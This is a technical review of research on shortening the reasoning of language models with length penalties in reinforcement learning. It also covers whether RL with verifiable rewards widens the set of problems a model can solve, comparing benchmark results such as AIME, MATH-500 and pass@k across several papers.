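*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* re-ran this penalty and found a larger effect in the same direction. After 800 steps, a GRPO control scored 41.0% on AIME 2024 and 87.2% on MATH-500. With Arora and Zanette's penalty at α = 0.2, AIME was almost unchanged at 41.3%, but MATH-500 fell to 60.5%. Even α = 0.01 lowered MATH-500 to 76.0%. If the re-run kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Arora and Zanette leave out, that would help explain why such a small coefficient lowered accuracy so much. A fixed limit of 4,000 tokens left MATH-500 almost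 unchanged at 86.5% but reduced AIME, where many solutions need more tokens, to 32.5%.

Li and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy on hard problems when they penalized the 1.5B model by a fixed amount for every step of reasoning (a passage of roughly 350 tokens). On AIME 2024, average length fell from 12,571 tokens to 3,264 and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 25.2%. On AIME 2025, length fell from 12,247 tokens to 2,702 and accuracy fell from 23.5% to 20.6%. Average accuracy over five benchmarks nevertheless rose from 47.7% to 49.1%, mainly because accuracy rose eight points on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

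The loss in accuracy is larger when measured against a control. Li and colleagues also trained a version that rewarded useful steps but had no length penalty. It scored 32.5% on AIME 2024 and 24.3% on AIME 2025, using about 8,000 tokens on each. The version with the fixed penalty scored 7.3 and 3.7 points lower.

### One model, two results

The largest reported accuracy loss on AIME 2025 is 8.75 percentage points, for ART, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 trained to give shorter answers (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Length Value Model*) tested the released ART model and its base with the same prompts, sampling settings and answer checker. ART scored 51.25% with 5,599 tokens per answer, 15% fewer than the base, which scored 60.00% with 6,595.

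Zhang and colleagues also shortened the base model's answers without retraining it. They trained a second network to predict, at every token, how much text remained, and used its predictions to raise the probability of tokens that led to shorter answers. At 5,611 tokens, almost exactly ART's length, the base model scored 54.17%, so two-thirds of ART's loss in accuracy occurred without any length training. This suggests that shortening the answers itself made this model less accurate, unless the steering method did avoidable damage. The remaining difference of 2.9 points could come from ART's training or from noise. All the scores in the comparison are multiples of 1/240, which fits eight answers to each of 30 questions, so the difference would be seven answers out of 240.

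By contrast, Wu and colleagues report that in their own test, accuracy was 60.83% both before and after training, while average length fell from 6,900 tokens to 5,100. The two groups measured different lengths as well as different accuracies, so they probably used different test conditions or versions of the model. The published figures are not enough to determine which result is more typical.

Even in the more favourable test, something was lost. Before training, at least one of eight answers was correct on 83.33% of the questions, or 25 out of 30. Afterwards it was 76.67%, or 23 out of 30. Wu and colleagues applied the same approach to five other Qwen3 models, with these results on AIME 2025:

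| Model | Tokens per answer | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14,900 → 8,900 | 13.33% → 24.58% | 26.67% → 36.67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17,700 → 11,200 | 35.00% → 38.75% | 60.00% → 60.00% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9,100 → 4,800 | 45.42% → 46.67% | 66.67% → 70.00% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20,900 → 16,000 | 75.83% → 76.25% | 90.00% → 86.67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,900 → 12,800 | 65.83% → 67.08% | 86.67% → 83.33% |
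| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,900 → 5,100 | 60.83% → 60.83% | 83.33% → 76.67% |

Average accuracy never fell. Scores in the last column fell by only one or two questions for the three models that started with the highest average accuracy. The weakest model gained the most, but much of that gain may have come from ordinary reinforcement learning, since there is no control without a length target.

### The case that the training is at fault

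Liu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers blamed the length penalty for problems that came from faults in the training algorithm. They trained the 7B model on 40,000 competition questions with the simplest penalty, a hard limit of 4,000 tokens, and looked for what went wrong.

A tight limit makes the reward noisy, because many answers that would have been correct become failures. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each small group's rewards, and the noise distorts this step. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers became shorter. When Liu and colleagues instead divided by the standard deviation over the whole batch of 512 problems, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended some three points higher at about the same length.

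Clipping caused another problem. It limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, and a token that reaches the limit contributes nothing more to that update. Only about 1% of tokens reached it, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning changes direction. Clipping them narrowed the range of approaches the model tried, and raising the upper limit kept that range wide.

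The limit also left the model with nothing to learn from many problems. At the start of training, all 16 answers to nearly half the problems earned zero, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 answers were correct on nearly 40% of the problems, and these problems drew the model towards answers of about 2,000 tokens even though the limit allowed 4,000. Liu and colleagues replaced both sorts of problem with newly sampled ones. Answers then shortened quickly before growing again to the limit.

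With all three changes, which make up the DLER recipe, the 7B model's average answer over five benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. On AIME 2024, its average answer fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, while accuracy went from 55.4% to 55.6%. On MATH, its average answer fell from 3,999 tokens to 1,634, while accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.2%. The 1.5B model's average answer fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and its AIME accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%.

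This is good evidence that poor training caused part of the accuracy loss in earlier work, since the same model under the same limit did better once the algorithm changed. It does not show that shortening the reasoning has no effect on accuracy, because the reported comparison is with the original models, which had not received the same improved training without a length limit. Liu and colleagues also tried several other length penalties within their recipe, and none produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate. The results all fell along the same curve, so a trade-off between length and accuracy remained even with better training.

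*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a less favourable outside test of the released 7B model. The model scored 49.5% on AIME 2024, against 52.4% for the original, and 35.6% on AIME 2025, against 39.4%. It beat the original on two easier sets, by 1.6 points on AMC 2023 and 1.1 on MATH-500. It lost accuracy only on the hardest problems, as one would expect from a limit of 4,000 tokens.

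### Shorter answers that beat the control

The best evidence against a general price comes from the method that *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes, called GR3. It multiplies the reward R by a factor that falls with length:

R · 1 / (1 + α·L/m),

where L is the length of the answer and m is the average length of all the answers to the same problem. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so the model cannot make up for a mistake by being brief.

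A strong penalty can make training discourage correct answers, so the researchers chose α using a test at the start of training. They measured how often a correct answer of average length would earn less than the group's average reward, and kept the largest α for which that almost never happened, 0.33. They also left out groups in which every answer was correct.

The 7B model trained with GR3 used fewer tokens than a GRPO control and was more accurate on all four mathematics sets. On AIME 2024 it scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, against 57.1% with 11,079 for the control. On AIME 2025 it scored 46.9% with 8,582, against 44.7% with 12,540. On MATH-500 it scored 94.0% with 1,764, against 92.1% with 5,006. Its programming score on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower than the control's, at 41.6% with 7,504 tokens against 42.4% with 10,956.

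The paper suggests that GR3 beats the control because a long answer spreads the reward over many tokens that contribute little, while a shorter one concentrates it on the steps that matter. That is plausible, but comparing final scores does not test it directly.

GR3's answers on AIME are still more than twice as long as those of the DLER model. Raising α to 1.0 made GR3's answers much shorter but eliminated most of its accuracy gain over the original model. The two results are compatible because removing a quarter to a third of the tokens on hard problems can maintain or improve accuracy, while removing three-quarters may reduce it.

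### When to measure accuracy

Testing a model too early in training can also make it look less accurate than it will become. Wu and colleagues used about 200,000 hours of GPU time on training runs with the 1.5B model and a target of 4,000 tokens, and found that training had two stages. Answers first shortened rapidly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Length then levelled off while accuracy continued to change, and in many runs accuracy recovered. With one penalty, accuracy measured under a 32,000-token allowance fell and then rose again, so a run stopped at the low point would have shown a loss of accuracy that longer training removes.

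Arora and Zanette ended their runs after 100 steps, which may partly explain why their strongest penalty, α = 0.4, did so badly. They suspect that this penalty shortened the answers too fast for the model to adapt.

The token limit at test time matters just as much. Wu and colleagues compared four penalties, and the most aggressive gave the best accuracy when answers were limited to 2,000 tokens but did poorly when the limit was 32,000. It had raised the early part of the performance profile and lowered the late part, so someone who tested only at 2,000 tokens would have concluded that it was the best method.

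The choice of training problems could determine whether a run succeeded. Wu and colleagues separated the problems the model solved more than half the time from the rest. Training on only these easier problems worked as well as training on all of them, even when tested on AIME 2025. Training on only the harder problems made answers very short, and accuracy fell sharply. The model rarely answered the harder problems correctly, and GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. If one of four answers is correct, it has an advantage of 1.73, but if three are correct, each has an advantage of 0.58. The few correct answers that were rewarded were also short, because long ones received no reward, so the model learned to write short answers.

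When Liu and colleagues applied the DLER recipe to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, the average answer fell from 5,996 tokens to 2,735. Accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 and from 95.4% to 95.0% on MATH, but improved slightly on three other benchmarks. They attribute the losses to their training data, which came from public collections. Nvidia, where they work, had developed Nemotron with better problems, and they think the public ones were too few or too easy for a model at that level. They did not repeat the run with better data, so this explanation is untested.

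They found a repair that needed no further training. They took the changes that training had made to the model's weights, kept the largest quarter, scaled these down to 70% of their size and added them to the original weights. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 and 95.2% on MATH, with an average answer of 3,237 tokens. It recovered nearly all the accuracy but lost about a sixth of the saving in length.

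### When shorter reasoning costs nothing

Shortening a model's reasoning does not reduce accuracy when the removed tokens were not needed to reach the answer. When Arora and Zanette asked the original 7B model for the sum of 1 and 1, its response ran to more than a page and covered number lines, Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms and Roman numerals before giving the answer, 2. After training at α = 0.4, the model's response contained only the addition.

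Li and colleagues measured this waste by calculating, after each reasoning step, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Most steps barely changed that probability, and only 4% raised it substantially. Longer chains of thought contained a smaller share of useful steps.

Much of the waste is in attempts that would fail anyway, so shortening them doesn't reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues counted the passages, separated by blank lines, in the 7B model's reasoning on AIME 2024. Training cut the average from 245 passages to 108 for correct answers, and from 736 to 131 for wrong ones. By a rough calculation from these averages, about three-quarters of the total saving came from wrong answers.

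On easy problems, a model can at first use fewer tokens with little loss of accuracy. In Arora and Zanette's experiment, the 7B model halved its token use on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Cutting further, from 813 tokens to 249, lowered accuracy by another 2.8 points, and cutting to 106 lowered it by another 6.6. Even grade-school problems need some reasoning steps, and once the unnecessary text is gone, each further cut removes some of those steps.

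More capable models need fewer tokens for the same problem. Before any training, the 7B model solved 93% of MATH-500 with about 4,000 tokens per answer, while the 1.5B model solved 85% with about 5,300. A capable model can therefore often stop sooner without losing accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily have more to cut. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct already wrote fairly concise answers, and Zhang and colleagues found the steep loss in this same model. How much a model can safely cut depends on how much it writes beyond what the problem requires, which depends on its earlier training as well as its ability.

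How much accuracy falls also depends on how the reasoning is shortened. Arora and Zanette fine-tuned the 7B model on the shortest correct answer to each problem, without reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on AIME fell from 55.7% to 20.0%, at 5,604 tokens. Cutting the original model off at 8,000 tokens gave 41.0%, with 6,737 tokens on average. On MATH-500, the same cut-off gave 88.6% with 3,321 tokens. Reinforcement learning with a mild length penalty (α = 0.1) taught the model to finish sooner, rather than just stopping it, and gave 92.1% with 2,824 tokens.

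### Adjusting the penalty to the problem

The most common remedy is to allow more tokens on harder problems. A training program can estimate difficulty from the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues took models already trained with DLER and trained them for 150 more steps, with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems the model solved more than half the time and 4,000 on the others. The 1.5B model's answers became another 15% shorter on average, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 did not change. The 7B model's answers became about 10% shorter, and its accuracy on AIME fell from 55.6% to 53.9%, which is eight fewer correct answers out of 480.

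Other methods set the standard separately for each problem. GR3 uses the average length of the model's answers to it. Li and colleagues use the median length of the correct answers, and an answer at or below the median pays nothing. For a longer one, their method works as follows:

1. The training program computes a total penalty in proportion to the excess. An answer 50% longer than the median pays half the full amount.
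2. It divides the reasoning into steps and estimates how much each step raised the probability of the correct answer.
3. It charges most of the penalty to steps that raised it little, and spares those that raised it a lot.
4. It applies the result only to answers that were correct.

The 1.5B model trained this way cut its average answer from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and raised its average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. A version that spread the same total penalty evenly over all steps reached the same average accuracy with 4,676 tokens, so targeting the penalty made answers about a quarter shorter. But on AIME 2025, the targeted version scored 23.3%, just below the original model's 23.5%, while the even version scored 25.4%. Accuracy on AIME also fell sharply when the weight of the stepwise signal in training rose above about 0.4.

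Adjusting the length limit automatically during training can cause problems. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with a limit that always counted the longest tenth of the model's correct answers as failures. Such a limit keeps tightening, because there is always a longest tenth. The model did better than it did under a fixed limit when it had 4,000 tokens at test time, but the same or worse when it had 32,000. Training also became less stable.

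### Penalising only correct answers

A length penalty that also applies to wrong answers rewards a model for giving up. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that simply adding a length term to the reward quickly shortened responses and reduced task performance at every weight tested. Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes the incentive to give up.

Training a model to reason in fewer tokens must still count wrong answers as failures. When Wu and colleagues excluded wrong answers from training, the model was rewarded for short correct answers but not for overlong correct ones, so only length separated success from failure. After 400 steps the answers collapsed, and the model stopped reasoning. When training instead ignored every overlong answer, nothing discouraged length, and after about 200 steps the model began to write overlong answers that were nearly all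 wrong.

Two other arrangements worked better. When training ignored only the answers that were correct but too long, the model became more accurate than under the plain limit and wrote somewhat longer answers. Stopping generation at the 4,000-token target during training gave the best balance between accuracy and length. The earlier runs had allowed 16,000 tokens and withheld the reward above 4,000. With the lower cap, wrong answers were no longer much longer than right ones, so the model was less likely to associate length with error.

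Applying the length penalty only to correct answers doesn't protect accuracy on easy problems, because almost every answer to them is correct and therefore penalised. Arora and Zanette's reward limits the penalty in this way, but training with it still lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 27 points in the re-run. GR3 avoids the problem by choosing α cautiously and skipping groups in which every answer is correct.

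### Several short attempts in parallel

A model that answers in a quarter of the tokens can make several attempts in the time it once needed for one. Liu and colleagues timed both 7B models on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The original took an average of 93 seconds to answer an AIME question once, and the DLER model took 24. They also let each model make many attempts at once and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. The original reached 83.3% with 16 attempts in 221 seconds, and the DLER model reached the same score in 85 seconds.

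To do so, the model with shorter answers needed 256 attempts. At the average lengths the paper reports, that is about 830,000 tokens per question, nearly four times the original's 210,000. It was still faster because a processor can generate many short answers at the same time. An operator with an idle processor would benefit from this, but one who pays per token would spend more. For the 1.5B models, short attempts took both less time and fewer tokens. Reaching 80% took 128 short attempts, 52 seconds and about 450,000 tokens, compared with 64 long attempts, 229 seconds and about 1.1 million tokens.

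The 7B model needed 16 times as many attempts, which also suggests that each short attempt is less likely to solve the hardest questions, although average accuracy hardly changed. The gain still depends on reliably checking the answers.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale

Developers of large commercial models face the same choice. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describes two models trained from the same base. The company kept stricter limits on length when it trained the standard model, in order to contain the cost of running it, and relaxed the length penalty for a second version called Speciale. Speciale wrote more and scored higher:

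| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 tokens | 96.0%, 23,000 tokens |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92.5%, 19,000 tokens | 99.2%, 27,000 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3%, 16,000 tokens | 88.7%, 27,000 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.4%, 7,000 tokens | 85.7%, 16,000 tokens |

The results are consistent with shorter reasoning reducing accuracy, but the two models differ in more than length. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks, whereas it also trained the standard model on general and agentic tasks. Speciale's training also included data and a reward method from the company's earlier work on mathematical proofs. Any of these differences could account for part of Speciale's higher accuracy. For the standard model, DeepSeek accepted an AIME score about three points lower in exchange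 for answers 30% shorter.

### Kimi K2.5 and Toggle

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tried to avoid trading accuracy for shorter reasoning with a method called Toggle (Kimi Team, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). Training alternates between two phases, one with a token limit and one without, each lasting a fixed number of steps.

In the budgeted phase, an answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget for that problem. The budget is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers, measured once at the start of training, and applies only to problems on which the model's average accuracy is already above a threshold. In the unbudgeted phase, the model can write up to the maximum length on every problem and still earn the full reward.

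The team tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and reports that it cut output by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Training covered only mathematics and programming, but answers also became shorter on tests of general and scientific knowledge.

The team included the unbudgeted phase because it found that models trained under a fixed budget could not make good use of a larger one later. They kept to the abbreviated style they had learned, even on complex problems that needed more reasoning. The DLER model behaves similarly. On AIME, it was allowed 32,000 tokens in testing but used about 3,200 on average, less than the 4,000 it had been allowed in training.

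## Does reinforcement learning let a model solve more problems, or only succeed in fewer tries?

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.10 per attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first with probability 0.80 and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) rises from 0.10 to 0.40. With k attempts per problem, the base model's expected share of problems solved is 1 − 0.9^k. The trained model's expected share is (1 − 0.2^k)/2, which never exceeds one half.

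| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 49.6% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50.0% |

With seven or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems on average. Training cut the expected number of attempts on the first problem from 10 to 1.25 but left the model unable to solve the second. Researchers disagree about how often RLVR has this effect on real models, and whether it can also teach them to solve problems that the base model almost never solves.

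### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that RLVR narrows coverage. For mathematics, they took four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) and compared each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They used six problem sets, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. Yue's team sampled 128 answers per problem on most sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

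The trained models did better on every problem set when each model had one attempt per problem. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME results, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models still overtook them with more attempts. Programming models and a model that reasons about images showed the same pattern.

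Comparing which problems each model solved gives a similar result. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of LiveCodeBench problems, a programming model solved 23 before training and 20 after, with 19 solved both times. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with no successes.

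The loss grew as training continued. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and reduced pass@256 by another 4.4. Stopping after step 150 would have kept most of the pass@1 gain and nearly all of the original pass@256.

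Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms in this setting. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the 821 test problems, and all six slightly beat it on MATH500. These differences are too small to show that training widened coverage, but they show that raising pass@1 does not always narrow it.

### Lucky guesses

When a base model solves a problem only after many tries, it might have guessed the answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%.

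On GSM8K, both models answered 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed questions that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model answered seven hard ones, of which five had a sound solution, one did not, and one was ambiguous. The trained model answered six, and four had a sound solution.

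These samples are small, but they give no sign that guessing favours the base model. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass unit tests by luck. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the comparison can change when an attempt counts only if its reasoning is also correct.

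### Distillation and better sampling

Training can widen coverage when it brings in information from outside. In distillation, for example, a model learns to imitate the output of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored well above that base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect wider coverage, so the lack of a similar gain from RLVR is evidence that RLVR does not widen it.

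They also used perplexity to test whether the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability, on average, to each token of a text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more likely answers. Two problems are a very small sample, and an answer thousands of tokens long can have low perplexity yet still be extremely unlikely as a whole.

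If training mainly raises the probability of answers the base model already favours, sampling differently from the base model should have a similar effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tries this. It aims to sample from the power distribution, in which the probability of each complete answer is proportional to p^α, where p is the answer's probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. An answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 2^α times as likely.

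This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose token a begins one possible answer, with probability 0.4, and token b begins three, with probability 0.2 each. At α = 2, the weights for starting with a and b under the power distribution are

a: 0.4² = 0.16
b: 3 · 0.2² = 0.12,

so the sampler starts with a 57% of the time. The equivalent low temperature squares the totals instead, giving 0.16 for a and 0.6² = 0.36 for b, so the sampler starts with a only 31% of the time. The power distribution favours a first token that leads to one very likely answer, while low temperature favours a token that leads to many less likely ones.

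No program can compute the power distribution directly, because that would require adding up the weights of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total weight is unknown:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
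3. The algorithm compares the probabilities of the old and new versions and accepts or rejects the new one by a rule that favours likelier text.
4. After several such revisions, the model extends the text by another block, and the process repeats.

The method uses no training, answer key or checker. Karan and Du report that its one-attempt accuracy nearly matches GRPO's on MATH500 and can exceed it on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training domain. Its answers also stay varied, so its pass@k is well above the GRPO model's. The sampler needs extra computation on every question, whereas reinforcement learning needs it mostly once, during training. On these tasks, then, much of RLVR's improvement in pass@1 is a gain in speed, since the base model can reach similar accuracy by spending longer on each answer.

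### Training that widened coverage

Other experiments have found wider coverage after reinforcement learning. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. They reported higher pass@k than the base model, with the largest gains where the base model had done worst. Yue and colleagues found that coverage kept falling over 450 training steps, so longer training alone probably does not explain the difference between the two results.

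Longer training cannot help with a problem on which every sampled answer fails, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a curriculum to get past this obstacle. Each of its three rounds has four steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, and the training program records when the first correct answer appears.
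2. The program selects ten problems that the model solves only after slightly more than 32 attempts, and ten that are just out of reach at 256.
3. A teacher supplies worked solutions to these 20 problems, and the model learns to imitate them.
4. Ordinary GRPO follows, on a range of problems that includes hard ones but also enough that the model can sometimes solve.

Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the curriculum raised mean pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The average change under ordinary RLVR was small because large gains and losses offset each other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, slightly above the 33.3% it reached with the curriculum.

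Two features of the experiment weaken the result. First, the curriculum includes imitation of a teacher, which may widen coverage, so the gain over ordinary RLVR cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Second, some starting scores look far too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt, whereas the older and smaller 7B model in Arora and Zanette's tests solved about 93%. A tight token limit or an unrecognised answer format could produce such a low score. In that case, a model could appear to gain coverage merely by learning to finish within the limit or format its answers correctly.

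In the paper's problem-by-problem counts, the curriculum-trained model solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed on every attempt, and failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded. These counts do not always match the paper's scores. The paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the pass@256 scores imply 53.

### Agents that search

Tool-using agents provide another test, because researchers can limit both the number of attempts and the length of each one. Zhai and colleagues use PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of tool interaction. At T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

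They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required a search tool. They then tested it on 100 questions of each of three types, with 64 attempts per question. Comparison questions need two independent searches, bridge questions need the result of the first search to make the second, and mathematics problems served as a control without search.

| Type of question | Solved by base model | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
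|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained agent did slightly worse with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. The scores were equal at about four attempts, and the trained agent's lead then grew to four points at 64 attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

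Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is weak. If training had no real effect on coverage, a split at least as uneven as five questions gained and one lost would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Pooling both types of search question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The test also used only one model.

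On bridge questions, both the base agent and the trained one stopped improving after two rounds of search, so training did not teach longer chains of searches. In the trained agent's successful attempts, the reasoning about search results was harder for the base model to predict than the search queries were. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the gain came from a shift in probability among strategies the base model already had, towards those that more often led to a correct answer.

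Zhai and colleagues also trained a version to imitate 200 expert demonstrations on the same questions. It solved only 73 bridge questions, and its searches were less varied, averaging 15 different search sequences per question compared with the base model's 40. Imitation therefore narrowed coverage here, although it had widened coverage in Yue and colleagues' distillation test. The two tests used very different demonstrations. DeepSeek's came from a powerful reasoning model, while Zhai and colleagues built theirs from the benchmark's notes on which passages support each answer.

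### One method, both outcomes

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both wider and narrower coverage in one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They sampled 1,024 answers to each test question. One of the tests, BoxNet, is a planning task about moving coloured boxes to target squares, and neither copy was trained on it. Each cell gives the scores for the base model, the copy trained on mathematics and the copy trained on both, in that order.

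| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0%, 87.1%, 88.1% | 97.8%, 96.6%, 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7%, 33.5%, 44.4% | 90.0%, 83.3%, 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0%, 24.0%, 31.2% | 76.7%, 83.3%, 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7%, 25.8%, 31.6% | 63.1%, 63.7%, 60.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7%, 46.0%, 45.4% | 100%, 97.5%, 98.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8%, 9.9%, 11.2% | 34.0%, 51.0%, 67.0% |

Pass@1 rose in every case, while pass@1024 rose in some and fell in others. Some of these changes mean little. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. On AIME 2024, the copy trained on mathematics failed two questions that the base model had solved, one in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in just one. On AIME 2025, it solved two that the base model had not. Cheng and colleagues calculate that chance alone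 would produce a split this uneven half the time.

On one CodeContests problem, which asks for a sum of differences between up to 100,000 numbers, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. At least one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. The copy trained on programming failed every time because all its programs were too slow. On another problem, the trained copy succeeded 74 times and the base model never did. Overall, the copy failed on 22 problems that the base model solved, and solved 12 that the base model didn't. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

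BoxNet provides the best evidence of a gain, particularly with a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, trained on the same mathematics problems. After training, Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. It still solved all 16 questions it had solved before, though less often, and it solved 14 new ones. Sampling noise cannot plausibly explain 14 gains with no losses. On one of the new questions, Gemma went from 0 correct attempts out of 1,024 to 749.

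### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes with a simplified model of reasoning. Faced with a problem x, the policy first picks a strategy z, such as sorting a list or checking every case, and then writes an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

A strategy is valid for a problem if it can lead to a correct answer. Training on one problem also changes which strategy the model chooses on others, with a larger effect on problems it represents more similarly. For a new problem, each strategy in effect gains support from every training problem where it is valid, weighted by that similarity.

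The researchers prove what happens if training runs until nothing changes, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model. The strategies with the most votes survive and the rest disappear. Among the survivors, the base model's relative preferences stay the same. The probability of choosing a valid strategy on the new problem becomes

P(valid after training) = P₀(surviving and valid) / P₀(surviving),

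where P₀ is the probability under the base model.

Suppose the base model picks strategy A with probability 0.9, B with 0.099 and C with 0.001, and always carries out its chosen strategy perfectly. If training eliminates A and keeps the ratio of B to C the same, B then has probability 0.99 and C has 0.01. The success rate on a new problem that only A can solve falls from 90% to zero. On a problem that only B can solve, it rises from 9.9% to 99%. On a problem that only C can solve, it rises from 0.1% to 1%, which raises pass@100 from about 10% to 63%. Training therefore increases coverage on the last problem without teaching the model a new strategy.

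A second theorem gives conditions under which the base model or the trained one has the higher coverage on a whole benchmark. The general version has a parameter α for the share of problems affected. With α = 0.2 and 1,024 attempts, the conditions are as follows:

- **Lost coverage.** Training removes every valid strategy for at least 20% of the problems, and the base model's success rate is 0.29% or less on at most 5% of them. The base model's pass@1024 is then more than 10 points higher.
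- **Gained coverage.** The base model's success rate is 0.024% or less on at least 20% of the problems, and the trained model's is 0.29% or less on at most 5%. The trained model's pass@1024 is then more than 5 points higher.

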